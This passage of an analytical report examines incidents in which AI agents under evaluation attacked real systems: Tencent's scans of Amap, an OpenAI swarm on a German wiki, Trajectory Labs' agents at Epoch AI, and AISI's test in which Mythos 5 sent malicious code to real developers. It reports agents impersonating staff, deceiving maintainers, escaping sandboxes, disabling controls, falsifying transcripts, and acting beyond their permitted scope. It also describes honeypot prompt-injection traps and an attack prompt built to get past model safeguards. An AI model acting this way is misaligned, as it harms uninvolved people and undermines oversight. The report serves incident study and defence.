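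Tencent's reply confirmed the researchers' guess about the organisation but contradicted their guess about the model. Both guesses had relied partly on the letters HY. If Tencent's account is correct, those letters identified the team that ran the sandbox, not the model inside it. Companies test their competitors' models all the time, so a sandbox's name is poor evidence of which model is inside, even when it is a good indication of who runs the sandbox.

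Tencent's admission is easier to believe than its denial. The company had little to gain from admitting that its agents had misbehaved on a rival's service, but denying that Hunyuan was involved protects the reputation of its own models. Sources close to the company are not an independent check on that denial. The code's resemblance to GLM fits the denial, but Hy4's first place in the classifier's ranking does not. TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!* reports that the researchers could not conclusively identify the models.

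Tencent and the Swarmchasers agree that there was no sign of coordination. Tencent's denial of deliberate targeting is harder to assess. The tasks asked for figures about Amap's users, so somebody must have chosen Amap as a source or let a program choose it. But this does not show that anyone wanted the agents to get around Amap's defences.

### Preliminary and final counts

Reports of the case give different totals for the number of scans. Tom's Hardware, using the preliminary report, gives 2,048 up to 4 October, including 1,810 on that day. TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*, which covers the full report, gives 2,372 up to the same date and more than 2,600 by 8 October. The Indian Express gives 2,818 for the whole period.

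The full report added 324 scans for a period the preliminary report had already covered. Some may date from the last hours of 4 October, since the preliminary report came out that day. The researchers may also have found scans they had missed or widened their definition. For example, the full report includes an attempt to get data from a cancer-statistics dashboard in British Columbia, which is unrelated to Amap.

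The figure of 2,818 is compatible with "more than 2,600", but that would be an odd way to round it, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Lianhe Zaobao and Boursorama's *Tencent affirme que ses agents IA ont adopté un comportement de navigation* also give 2,818, but they do not confirm it independently, because Boursorama's article is a machine translation of a Reuters story and Lianhe Zaobao drew on Reuters and Bloomberg. The most precise total for the whole period is 2,818 recorded attempts, well over half of them on one day.

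The inbox count also changed. Infobae reports that 13 of 14 readable inboxes came from Tencent Cloud, Tom's Hardware gives 15 of 16, and TechRadar gives 17 of 17 for the finished investigation. The totals probably rose because the researchers found more inboxes as the agents kept running. They probably also dropped the Iraqi inbox, since the final count has no exceptions. Dropping it is reasonable if it looked like a person's, but the result would be circular if they excluded it for its address.

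### What the "claude" labels are worth

In the preliminary report, 211 scans, about a tenth of the total, carried the label "claude". This suggests that Anthropic's model powered at least some of the agents, but the strength of this evidence depends on how often Claude would use that name and how often another model would.

The Swarmchasers asked Tencent's Hy3 model which AI model it was and which company had trained it. Tom's Hardware and Infobae both report that it answered "Claude" in 29 of 36 trials. Suppose that Claude always names itself correctly, that only Claude and Hy3 are candidates, and that a label is equivalent to an answer. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the evidence E, which here is the name "Claude":

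$$\frac{P(\text{Claude}\mid E)}{P(\text{Hy3}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{Claude})}{P(\text{Hy3})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{Claude})}{P(E\mid \text{Hy3})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which here is 1 divided by 29/36, or about 1.24. Someone who started with even odds would end with odds of 36 to 29 in favour of Claude, a probability of 36/65, or about 55%. The name barely changes the odds because Hy3 uses it nearly as often as Claude would.

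With only 36 trials, and assuming they were independent, Hy3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. The final probability for Claude would then be between 53% and 61%, so the evidence would still be weak.

Together, the 211 labels provide little more evidence than a single observation. Agents in the same fleet probably shared a model and had similar instructions, so whatever produced one label probably produced many of the others. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the ratio once for each label, which would treat the labels as independent and give odds of more than 10 billion billion to one in favour of Claude.

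How a model answers when asked its name may also be a poor guide to how it labels its scans. Hy3 gave its name because someone asked for it, whereas the agents were choosing tags for their own scans and left "claude" off about nine-tenths of them. In the researchers' tests, Claude models never put their own name in a tag. If Claude tags scans "claude" less often than another model that might be behind the fleet, the labels are evidence that the fleet was not running Claude. For illustration, if Claude would label 1% of its scans this way and the other model 10%, the likelihood ratio would be 0.1, and a 50% probability that the fleet was running Claude would fall to about 9%.

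The researchers caution that their model tests were small, so a finding of "never" is uncertain. If Claude labeled a tenth of its scans, a set of 20 tests would still contain no label about 12% of the time.

Some agents told the researchers that they were Claude running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to NDTV, the researchers think it more plausible that Tencent gave the agents instructions like those in that tool, which tell a model to call itself Claude Code. Any model that followed them would give the same name, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the name would not change the odds that the model was Claude. NDTV also mentions a more remote possibility, raised by the New York Times, that Tencent was evaluating models whose developers had trained them on text written by Claude.

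Tencent's reply also affects the calculation, because if no Hunyuan model was involved, Hy3 is the wrong model to compare with Claude. The reply does not rule out Claude, which is itself a third-party model to Tencent. More useful figures would be the rates at which GLM and other outside models call themselves Claude, both in answers and in labels. The preliminary report concluded that the fleet was "almost certainly not Claude" when Hunyuan was the researchers' leading alternative. The code style still supports this conclusion, but the tests would be more convincing if the researchers repeated them with other candidates.

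### OpenAI's link to the German wiki

For the German wiki, the network addresses that Von Arx and her colleagues examined are stronger evidence than the names the agents chose for themselves. According to collusion.wiki, 98.5% of about 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses to train and run its models. The researchers consider OpenAI the frontier AI company most reliant on Azure. But Azure has many other customers, so these addresses have the same weakness as the Tencent Cloud ones.

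Another set of addresses pointed more specifically to OpenAI. Within several minutes of an edit, the edited page usually received requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT-User, the tool its models use to fetch web pages on demand. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from that tool in June. An impostor could not easily send so many requests from OpenAI's own addresses. But customers' requests can also go through the tool, so this is better evidence that OpenAI's models were involved than that OpenAI was running the agents.

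The researchers therefore considered whether an outside customer might have been running OpenAI's models in Azure sandboxes, but thought it unlikely. Running so many agents for six weeks would have been unusual and expensive for anyone outside an AI company, and the researchers could not find the tasks in any public test. The agents also tried to tamper with the site and impersonate its administrators, and OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked at least one of these attempts. The safeguards are weaker evidence than the scale, because evaluators such as AISI sometimes run models with the filters off.

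Visits by OpenAI's staff provided further evidence. From 21 June, 13 new addresses that a public registry lists under OpenAI's name visited the wiki, and their browsing looked human. The agents stopped the next day. The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because they behaved very similarly. On 26 June, 33 of the addresses they attribute to OpenAI visited the wiki, so at least 20 of them presumably came from the group of 42.

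The first version of the report called these "OpenAI-related" addresses, and a later version called them "OpenAI employee" addresses. The earlier wording is safer because a registry identifies an organisation but does not show who was using its connection.

The visits strongly suggest that people at OpenAI knew about the wiki, and the timing suggests that they stopped the agents. A customer could still have been running the agents, because OpenAI could have shut down the customer's account after seeing the posts. Cable and colleagues cite OpenAI's later public confirmation that the swarm came from the company, which is much stronger evidence that it was not a customer's. The names and addresses do not show which OpenAI model was involved.

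### From the wiki to the urlquery scans

After OpenAI confirmed its role in the wiki activity, researchers could attribute traces found elsewhere by comparing them with that activity. Cable and colleagues attributed the attempts against Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare this way, based on shared targets, tactics and timing.

These three kinds of evidence differ in strength. The Amap case makes shared tactics less persuasive, because Tencent's agents independently used the same scanning service to get around restrictions. Shared targets are more distinctive, especially when the agents looked for the same obscure statistics, such as the Australian prescription figures in the wiki post that Majid and colleagues highlight. The collapse of both kinds of traffic on the same day is also strong evidence.

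The Australian attempts partly test the method. OpenAI, which could check its own records, has acknowledged its involvement in the intrusions that Australia's prime minister announced. If those intrusions include the attempts that Cable and colleagues found, as the researchers think likely, their comparison identified the right company. That is some reason to trust the same comparison for Data USA, but it is only one success, and the agents' interest in Australian data was unusually well documented.

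The rest of the scans are harder to attribute. The attempts against the University of New Mexico began one day after the first successful edit on the wiki, but Cable and colleagues do not claim a direct link. The scans from November 2025 came long before the wiki activity, and the most recent ones, from 16 September, came long after it, so neither group coincides with a burst of edits that would support a link. Tencent's agents appeared on urlquery.net less than two weeks after those September scans, so another developer's agents could also have been responsible for them.

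## Watching agents from the systems they contact

A site owner's server logs can show what happened after an agent's request arrived, which the public scan reports did not show. The owner can also set a trap or reply while the agent is still working, which a reader of public records usually can't do.

### What a server log records

A web server normally logs the time of each request, the network address it came from, the page it asked for, a status code and the size of the response. Most servers also log the user-agent string, the name the requesting program gives itself. The response size can help show whether a probe worked. If hundreds of attempts on a database produced the same short error page and one produced a much larger response, that one is worth checking first. But default settings often leave out the text a visitor submits through a form, so an attack sent that way can look like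 any other submission.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media. The company used its own logs and the agents' logs, which investigators recovered from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Few system owners will have the agents' logs, which can show how the agents prepared.

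Amap could use its logs to settle some points the Swarmchasers had to leave open. Amap expects visitors to send the cookies and tokens that a browser produces, while the agents' own programs sent plain scripted requests, according to TechRadar. The direct attempts should therefore have been easy to spot. The agents also sent 57 requests to four pre-production servers. The researchers saw no evidence that any of these servers answered, but whoever owns them could check. However, the agents obtained most of the entrance figures through a page-reading service that can supply copies up to 30 days old. When it supplies a stored copy, Amap receives no new request to log.

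Logs also help little when an agent does something the software permits. In the Melbourne gym case, where an agent cancelled a stranger's booking to move its user up a waiting list, the booking system may have recorded only an ordinary cancellation. The agent's conduct became known through its user, who could compare the result with what he had asked for. The gym would probably have noticed only if the other customer complained, and its staff might then have blamed a software fault. A log of which account made each change would help, because staff could search it for bookings cancelled by someone other than the holder.

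### Agents that identify themselves

Any program can put any name in its user-agent string, but signed requests are harder to fake. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. The operator's software uses the private key to sign each request, and the signature covers details such as the destination and an expiry time. The site checks the signature with the published key. Someone who copies the signature can't use it on another site or after it expires. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was using it by 2025.

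A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the private key. It does not show what the agent's task is and may not show whether a customer or an employee started the run. Signing is also voluntary, and attackers have good reason to avoid it. The security company Zenity Labs caught one operator who had told an agent not to reveal the name of its attack tool in any log, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026).

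Signatures would be more useful for agents under test, because the developer could add them outside the agent's control. Tencent's proxy only added a name, which anyone could copy, to the Amap agents' direct requests. If it had also signed those requests, and Tencent had published the key for checking the signatures, the recipients could have identified the company almost immediately. They still could not have identified the many Amap agents that went through somebody else's service.

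Counts of agent traffic may also miss an agent under test if it uses a plain script or borrows a scanning service's browser. The newsletter Agent Pulse cites June 2026 figures from HUMAN Security, in which the Comet browser accounts for 47.6% of observed agent traffic, Claude for 20.8% and the Atlas browser for 16.5%. These are all products with customers, so their shares are a poor guide to developers' own traffic.

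### Decoys for AI hackers

A decoy, or honeypot, is a system, page or credential that an owner sets up so that any contact with it reveals an intruder. Legitimate visitors have no reason to use it, so the owner doesn't have to pick out a few hostile requests from thousands of normal ones. It is harder to tell whether the intruder is an AI agent.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, added two tests for AI agents to a decoy server that appeared to offer remote logins. The first was prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model is likely to treat as an instruction. A conventional attack script would ignore the text, but a person might follow it. The second test therefore measured response times, because a person would respond more slowly than a model. In about three months, the researchers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and identified 8 potential AI agents.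 Ordinary scripts probably made up nearly all of this traffic, although an agent that ignored the planted text would have looked like a script. The project's web page, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later gave a total of 16,629,593 interactions.

Operators can adapt to both tests. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a LessWrong post about the project, acknowledges that an agent could add human-like delays and that the planted text will need regular updates. It argues that defenders still have the easier job, because they only need an agent to respond recognisably, not to do anything harmful.

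Some site owners use the same trick in sign-up forms. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* includes an email from a sender that described itself as an AI agent. By the sender's own count, 257 servers on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites, required an application to join, and eight of those application forms contained an instruction meant for bots. The largest server's form told any bot to ignore the other questions and answer 24 + 24. If the sender really was an agent, the email shows the method's weakness, since the agent recognised the trap and explained how it worked.

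AI agents can fall for decoys even when they suspect a trap. Horizon3, a cybersecurity company, found that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. In a sponsored interview with Kantrowitz, *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, put the figure for AI models at 92% and said they had remarked on a possible trap about 90% of the time. He may have been referring only to some of the models, since The Straits Times reports that some fell for decoys more than 90% of the time.

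Horizon3 has a commercial interest in these results, and the comparison depends on what agents and criminals each had to lose. An agent loses little by opening a suspicious file during a test, while a criminal who sets off an alarm may lose weeks of work. An agent that a developer is training or testing is more like the test agent, so decoys may work well on the kind of agent that caused most of the 2026 incidents. Decoys are less useful for estimating how many capable agents are active. A contributor to the forum discussion *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* argues that the most dangerous agent would recognise the traps and avoid them without leaving a trace.

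### Symantec's decoy model

Symantec, a security company, made its decoy look like an unprotected AI model. Attackers search for such models so that they can run their agents at someone else's expense. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the operators of one attack tool sent the decoy their entire working prompt, expecting a live model to carry it out. This let Symantec read the agent's instructions.

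The prompt left little doubt that this agent, unlike those on the German wiki, had operators who wanted it to break in. It defined about 74 tools and contained instructions to look for vulnerable systems, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. To get past a commercial model's safeguards, the prompt described reading secret keys as normal development work and banned words such as "illegal" from the model's replies.

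Symantec's findings, published on 21 October, describe a plan more than an attack, because the decoy did not execute the attackers' tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. A day after the prompt arrived, another address sent a script for installing mining software, which Symantec also captured without running. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that total is not a count of Skynet attacks, because most requests came from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec does not say how many attackers it saw or how many victims the tool had compromised.

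Zenity Labs had used similar sensors between March and May and detected three operators. Infobae reports that one sent a 140,000-character message that loaded an automated attack framework and directed it at a working French auction site. A decoy model can reveal an intended victim early enough for someone to send a warning. It will catch only a small share of such attacks, because attackers have many real models to choose from. SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly accessible servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting AI models.

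### Agents on Epoch AI's website

In October, Epoch AI used a decoy and direct contact on agents run by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, rather than by criminals. Trajectory Labs was testing whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. There were ten of these problems, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. Trajectory Labs also told the agents repeatedly never to stop or give up.

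On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's live site for administrators' credentials and the benchmark's private evaluation logs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Epoch noticed and opened a hotline for agents to write to its staff. In three hours, the hotline received 487 messages, and a decoy API endpoint (an address programs use to request data) that Epoch had planted received 36,411 requests. Some agents posed as real Epoch employees, and others as engineers or reviewers interested in the benchmark. A later investigation also found an attempted SQL injection and more than 200 attempts to reach the evaluation logs.

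The largest of these figures probably reflects the least serious activity. It averages about 910 requests per agent, or five a minute, which a simple loop could send, and the requests went to an endpoint that Epoch had set up for agents to find. The attempts on the evaluation logs are better evidence of what the agents were willing to do, because they targeted material that Epoch actually kept private.

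Trajectory Labs found the activity separately by rereading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch could not confirm this independently, as AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* notes. Trajectory Labs set up the agents and should know which model it used, but its statement is the only public evidence. The hotline could not establish which model was involved, because many of the agents using it were lying about who they were.

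The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents recognised that it was a copy and got back to the real site. Trajectory Labs added further restrictions, but agents later got past those too. They also found a way to exchange messages about weaknesses and methods of attack, which made them a swarm. In one case, an agent shared a technique for breaking into a deliberately vulnerable copy, and another used it to obtain credentials and complete its task.

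From 26 October, Epoch AI knowingly took part in further experiments in which the agents had internet access. The endpoint received more than 65,000 requests this time, and agents again tried SQL injection and impersonation. Because Epoch had agreed to this round, it is best counted separately from unauthorised access attempts. Epoch describes three events in October and says the agents accessed no private data. Reports differ on the number of agents. Punto Informatico gives 80 for the test, a figure that may include agents beyond the 40 or so that reached the live site on the first day.

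Trajectory Labs used its own decoy, a fake control that appeared to block internet access, in environments with no network connection. The agents disabled it in all three completed runs. Three runs are very few, but this version of the test put no outsider at risk. Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that the company has since admitted it should have obtained Epoch's permission before the first round, and that it now recommends isolated environments even for tests unrelated to hacking. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the company suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

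The instructions to persist make these results hard to generalise. Trajectory Labs says it never told the agents to break into anything or impersonate anyone. But it set a goal that honest work could not reach and told the agents not to give up, which discouraged them from reporting that the problems did not exist. The agents attempted intrusion under this pressure even with the safeguards built into the model's API switched on, but the results don't show how often they would do so on a solvable task. Running the impossible task again without the instructions to persist would help separate their effect from the model's own tendencies. Users also tell agents to keep going until a job is done, so the setting is plausible.

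### Writing to agents that are still running

The Swarmchasers had no system of their own for the Amap agents to attack, but they could try to contact the agents through their report. After publishing the preliminary version on 4 October, they noticed an agent using "fleet", their term for the group, which suggested that it had read the report. They then added text to the page that human readers could not see. According to NDTV, they used this text to direct agents to an inbox where they could request help fetching data, and to ask the agents which model they were, what their task was and who operated them.

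The invitation contained false claims that the service had already helped other agents retrieve information and could connect them with an assistant able to control a computer, TechRadar reports. The researchers were in fact answering through an intermediary. Messages began arriving on 7 October. One agent said its task was to check map information but declined to give more details about its system, citing security concerns. Another said Amap had blocked its Tencent sandbox, so it could not fetch the data itself. A third thanked the researchers after confirming that six location labels matched results it had obtained independently. Several agents claimed to be Claude.

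From that point, the researchers were affecting the behaviour they were studying. An agent that gets help with its task may make fewer attempts of its own, or may ask for things it would not otherwise have tried if it believes the helper can control a computer. The report itself may have changed the agents' behaviour before anyone wrote to them. The scans up to 4 October are therefore the best evidence of what the agents did when left alone, and those from 7 October onwards are the weakest. About 84% of the recorded attempts fall in the earlier period.

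Epoch's hotline has the same problem. It gave agents an easy way to impersonate staff, so the 487 messages don't measure how often agents would have done so unprompted. Contact may still be worthwhile for an owner under attack, because requests sent to a decoy don't go to a real system. Someone who mainly wants to measure behaviour would do better to watch first and make contact later.

Invisible text also reaches agents unrelated to the case. A journalist might send an AI agent to summarise the Swarmchasers' report, and the agent could follow the invitation too. Researchers therefore need to match each reply to a run they already know about. The exchange about the six location labels helps because researchers could compare the labels with what the fleet had been looking up.

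The reply about a Tencent sandbox may not be independent confirmation of who ran the agents, because the preliminary report had already linked them to Tencent Cloud and an agent that had read it could have repeated this. The name Claude could also have come from the report, which mentioned it when discussing the scan labels. A better test would be to ask about something the researchers had kept out of the report, such as the exact time of a run or the wording of an error message. A correct answer would suggest that the agent had taken part in the run, though it wouldn't show which model it was.

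A message can be good evidence even when its claims are false. The messages from the agents that falsely told Epoch they were employees show which data the agents wanted and that they were willing to impersonate staff to get it.

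## Monitoring agents during outside tests

A site owner can respond only to requests that reach its servers. An evaluator has more control, because it writes the agent's instructions, chooses what the agent can connect to and can end the run. Most of this control comes from decisions the evaluator makes before the run starts.

### What to settle before a run

The permitted scope should list the systems the agent may attack and specify what it may do on any other system it can reach. OpenAI (2026), whose model took part in AISI's July test, reports that the prompt named the networks agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. A list of forbidden systems will always be incomplete because testers would not think to include, for example, an unrelated programmer. It is safer to tell the agent that everything outside the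 permitted list is out of bounds.

The evaluator then needs to know that an agent can solve the task within that scope. Ideally, someone completes the task in the intended way, using the exact prompt and network settings the agents will get. Checking an earlier version is not enough, because a small change to the prompt can make the intended solution impossible.

What the agent can reach may differ from what the settings allow, so someone should test the connections from inside the sandbox. They should also check invented company names against real ones. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing company Irregular, recommends doing the name check before every run because people register new domains all the time.

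The logs of an outside test should include the transcript, the full chain of thought and the network traffic. The traffic log should be kept on a machine the agent can't alter, because METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own transcripts.

Alerts need to reach a person who knows what the test should look like and can stop every run without asking permission. That person has to be available outside office hours, since a test may start on a weekend, as AISI's did on a Saturday. The evaluator also needs a contact at each developer and an agreement on how soon to call. AISI's alarm went off on 28 July, and OpenAI dates AISI's message about OpenAI's model to 3 August, six days later.

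### AISI's July test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. An agent had to break into the network and find a flag, hidden data that proves it got in. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It left internet access open so agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 came from one Mythos 5 run, which lasted more than 30 hours according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*.

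The agent in that run could not find a way into the range. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, it inferred from the range's record of recent internet lookups that an automated process was checking GitHub. It searched GitHub for words from the exercise and found a developer's project with one of those words in its name. Activity around the project led it to a second developer, whose email address contained a term that also appeared in the range's records. The agent concluded that both developers were part of the exercise, though neither had any connection to it.

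The agent then offered the project a bug fix containing hidden malicious code, and a second account posing as an independent reviewer vouched for the fix. When another GitHub user warned publicly that it contained malware, the agent denied this and swapped in a new version, claiming to have corrected an accident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, it planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own denial so that the two would not look coordinated. The agent also emailed both developers under false names and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

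A GitHub user who was suspicious of the agent's code ran it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly controlled that environment and looked for GitHub credentials, but found none. The maintainer then closed the request for security reasons and confirmed that the code was malicious, SC Media reports.

AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. The agents did affect some real systems. Chaos Labs reports that in another run, Mythos 5 created 145 GitHub repositories, and that malicious package information from them ran in at least 53 temporary environments that GitHub uses to check software for updates. GitHub builds those environments to run untrusted code, which probably explains why nothing worse followed.

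On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor. The evaluation team began examining the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. It notified GitHub before publishing its account and arranged for METR to review the incident independently.

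### Why the agents left the range

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counts five possible contributing factors in AISI's technical report. The most obvious is a mistake in the prompt. According to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), some runs on the newer, harder range used instructions written for the older one, which marked the intended entry point as out of bounds. An agent that obeyed those instructions could not succeed. The commenter also quotes a line from the system prompt that told agents not to give up if their first approach failed. Trajectory Labs' agents faced a similar combination.

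The faulty prompt can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI also points to the open internet connection, the lack of monitoring designed for the test, and the lack of any instruction not to deceive people. It was not previously clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

AISI later tried to find out whether telling them would have worked. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. To do this, they relied on the summary that an agent writes, and then continues from, when its history grows too long for the model to handle. The original summary described real people as "personas", so the agent carried its mistake into everything it did next.

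The researchers made this wording neutral and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with a simulator answering its commands so that nothing reached the internet. With all 16 statements, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

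The researchers find those three runs concerning, but the other 22 also matter, because an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks while evidence that the target was real stopped none. Evaluators should therefore write the prohibition down but not depend on it. It might work better in the operator's prompt, where such instructions normally go, than in a summary the agent believes it wrote itself.

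Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the agent continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it, though they had no access to information about the training.

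### Rates by model

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine of the ten runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.07% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

An exact binomial interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For $x$ runs with unsanctioned actions out of $n$, the lower limit $p_L$ is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing $x$ or more such runs. The upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing $x$ or fewer:

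$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025$$

For Mythos 5, $x$ is 9 and $n$ is 43. When $x$ is 0, the lower limit is 0. At face value, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ, since a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if both had the same underlying rate.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but AISI's were not. In one run, a Mythos 5 agent published an access token for its GitHub account. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared repository as a message board. One agent's decision could therefore add several runs to the count.

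Suppose, for illustration, that four of the nine Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds only because of something an earlier agent had left. Agents would then have started this behaviour on their own in 5 of 43 runs, or about 12%, with an interval from 4% to 25%. The 21% figure would still correctly describe this batch of runs, but it would be a poor forecast for a single run with nothing left over from others. Its interval would also be too narrow, because nine linked runs provide less information than nine independent ones.

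The same problem affects GPT-5.6 Sol's single run, in which the agent used the token the Mythos 5 agent had published. But OpenAI does not mention the token in describing the agent's second action, putting a server with exploit code on the public internet, so the run might have counted anyway.

There are other reasons not to treat the rates as properties of the models. The comparison would be unfair if one model received more of the faulty prompts or had more runs on the harder range. AISI also ended the remaining runs on 28 July, and some of those agents might have gone out of bounds if they had continued.

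Järviniemi and colleagues got very different numbers from a larger test, in which models attempted 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7%. Those runs began with a summary of failed attempts, which probably made the models more likely to take shortcuts. The two models ranked in the same order as in July, and that ranking seems more reliable than either pair of percentages.

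### A fictional company with a real domain

AISI had opened its internet connection on purpose. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July concerned tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Other companies using the same testing firm soon reported similar cases.

Irregular runs simulated attacks for AI developers before they release a model. One of its scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular invented the company's name and checked whether anyone was using it, but missed a little-known real domain. The agents' instructions contained the invented name and the simulated target's internal addresses. Most agents stayed inside the simulation. A few went to the real domain, which they could reach because the environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Some of those agents exploited weaknesses there, extracted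 credentials and got into a production database. In one run, the agent moved on to another site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials.

Anthropic's disclosure covered intrusions at three organisations. A day earlier, Irregular had told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar, and OpenAI published its account on 4 August. On 5 August, Meta disclosed a problem with an outside company's test of its model Muse Spark 1.1. NBC News reported that Google said in September that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Järviniemi and colleagues cite both the NBC News report and Meta's disclosure.

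Counting each announcement as a separate failure would be wrong. Irregular says that every disclosure after the one on 30 July referred to the same underlying issue, which came from a single scenario. That includes OpenAI's case, and Meta's if Irregular was its outside tester. Whether it includes Google's is unclear, because Irregular wrote before Google's announcement. The number of victims is best measured by counting the real organisations, since several developers' models may have entered the same one.

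Irregular also argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because the real site lacked common protections and most frontier models could easily have exploited it. This is a fair point about hacking skill, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the target was real, while another model stopped.

The developers share responsibility for the weak containment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that Anthropic had relied mostly on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now wants explicit limits in the prompt, a procedure for checking that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models while it made these changes. It has since resumed the tests with stricter requirements for the companies that run them, according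 to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). To prevent misunderstandings, Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that they had not always had the same understanding of what an agent could reach.

### Watching a run and reading it afterwards

Monitoring an agent during a run can prevent harm. AISI's agent spent more than a day researching, impersonating and emailing people, and a person watching could have stopped it when it created the first fake account. AISI noticed only because the agent used Tor, which the general security team was already looking for. An agent that opened accounts and sent emails over an ordinary connection might have continued until the test finished.

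Reviewing runs afterwards is slower but covers more. The alert led AISI to one malicious code change. AISI found the published token, the message board and GPT-5.6 Sol's server only when it went through all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages. It scanned them automatically, then had experts read what the scan had picked out. According to iTnews, AISI has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, with close to four million messages, for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

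Hacking tests are hard to monitor because the agent is supposed to attack things. Irregular says that ordinary security tools flag most of what an agent legitimately does in such a test. Its own incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If one run in 10,000 involved a real incident, a monitor that caught every incident but wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary runs would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results, so staff would be under pressure to dismiss the alarms quickly.

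A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can be misled by it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor, which checks transcripts after a run, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents. The agent had argued that its target was simulated, which made the attack look acceptable. Asking the model directly would not have been a reliable check either. In the recreated AISI run, Mythos 5 needed about four added facts before it usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Without them, it would probably have given the same wrong answer it was acting on.

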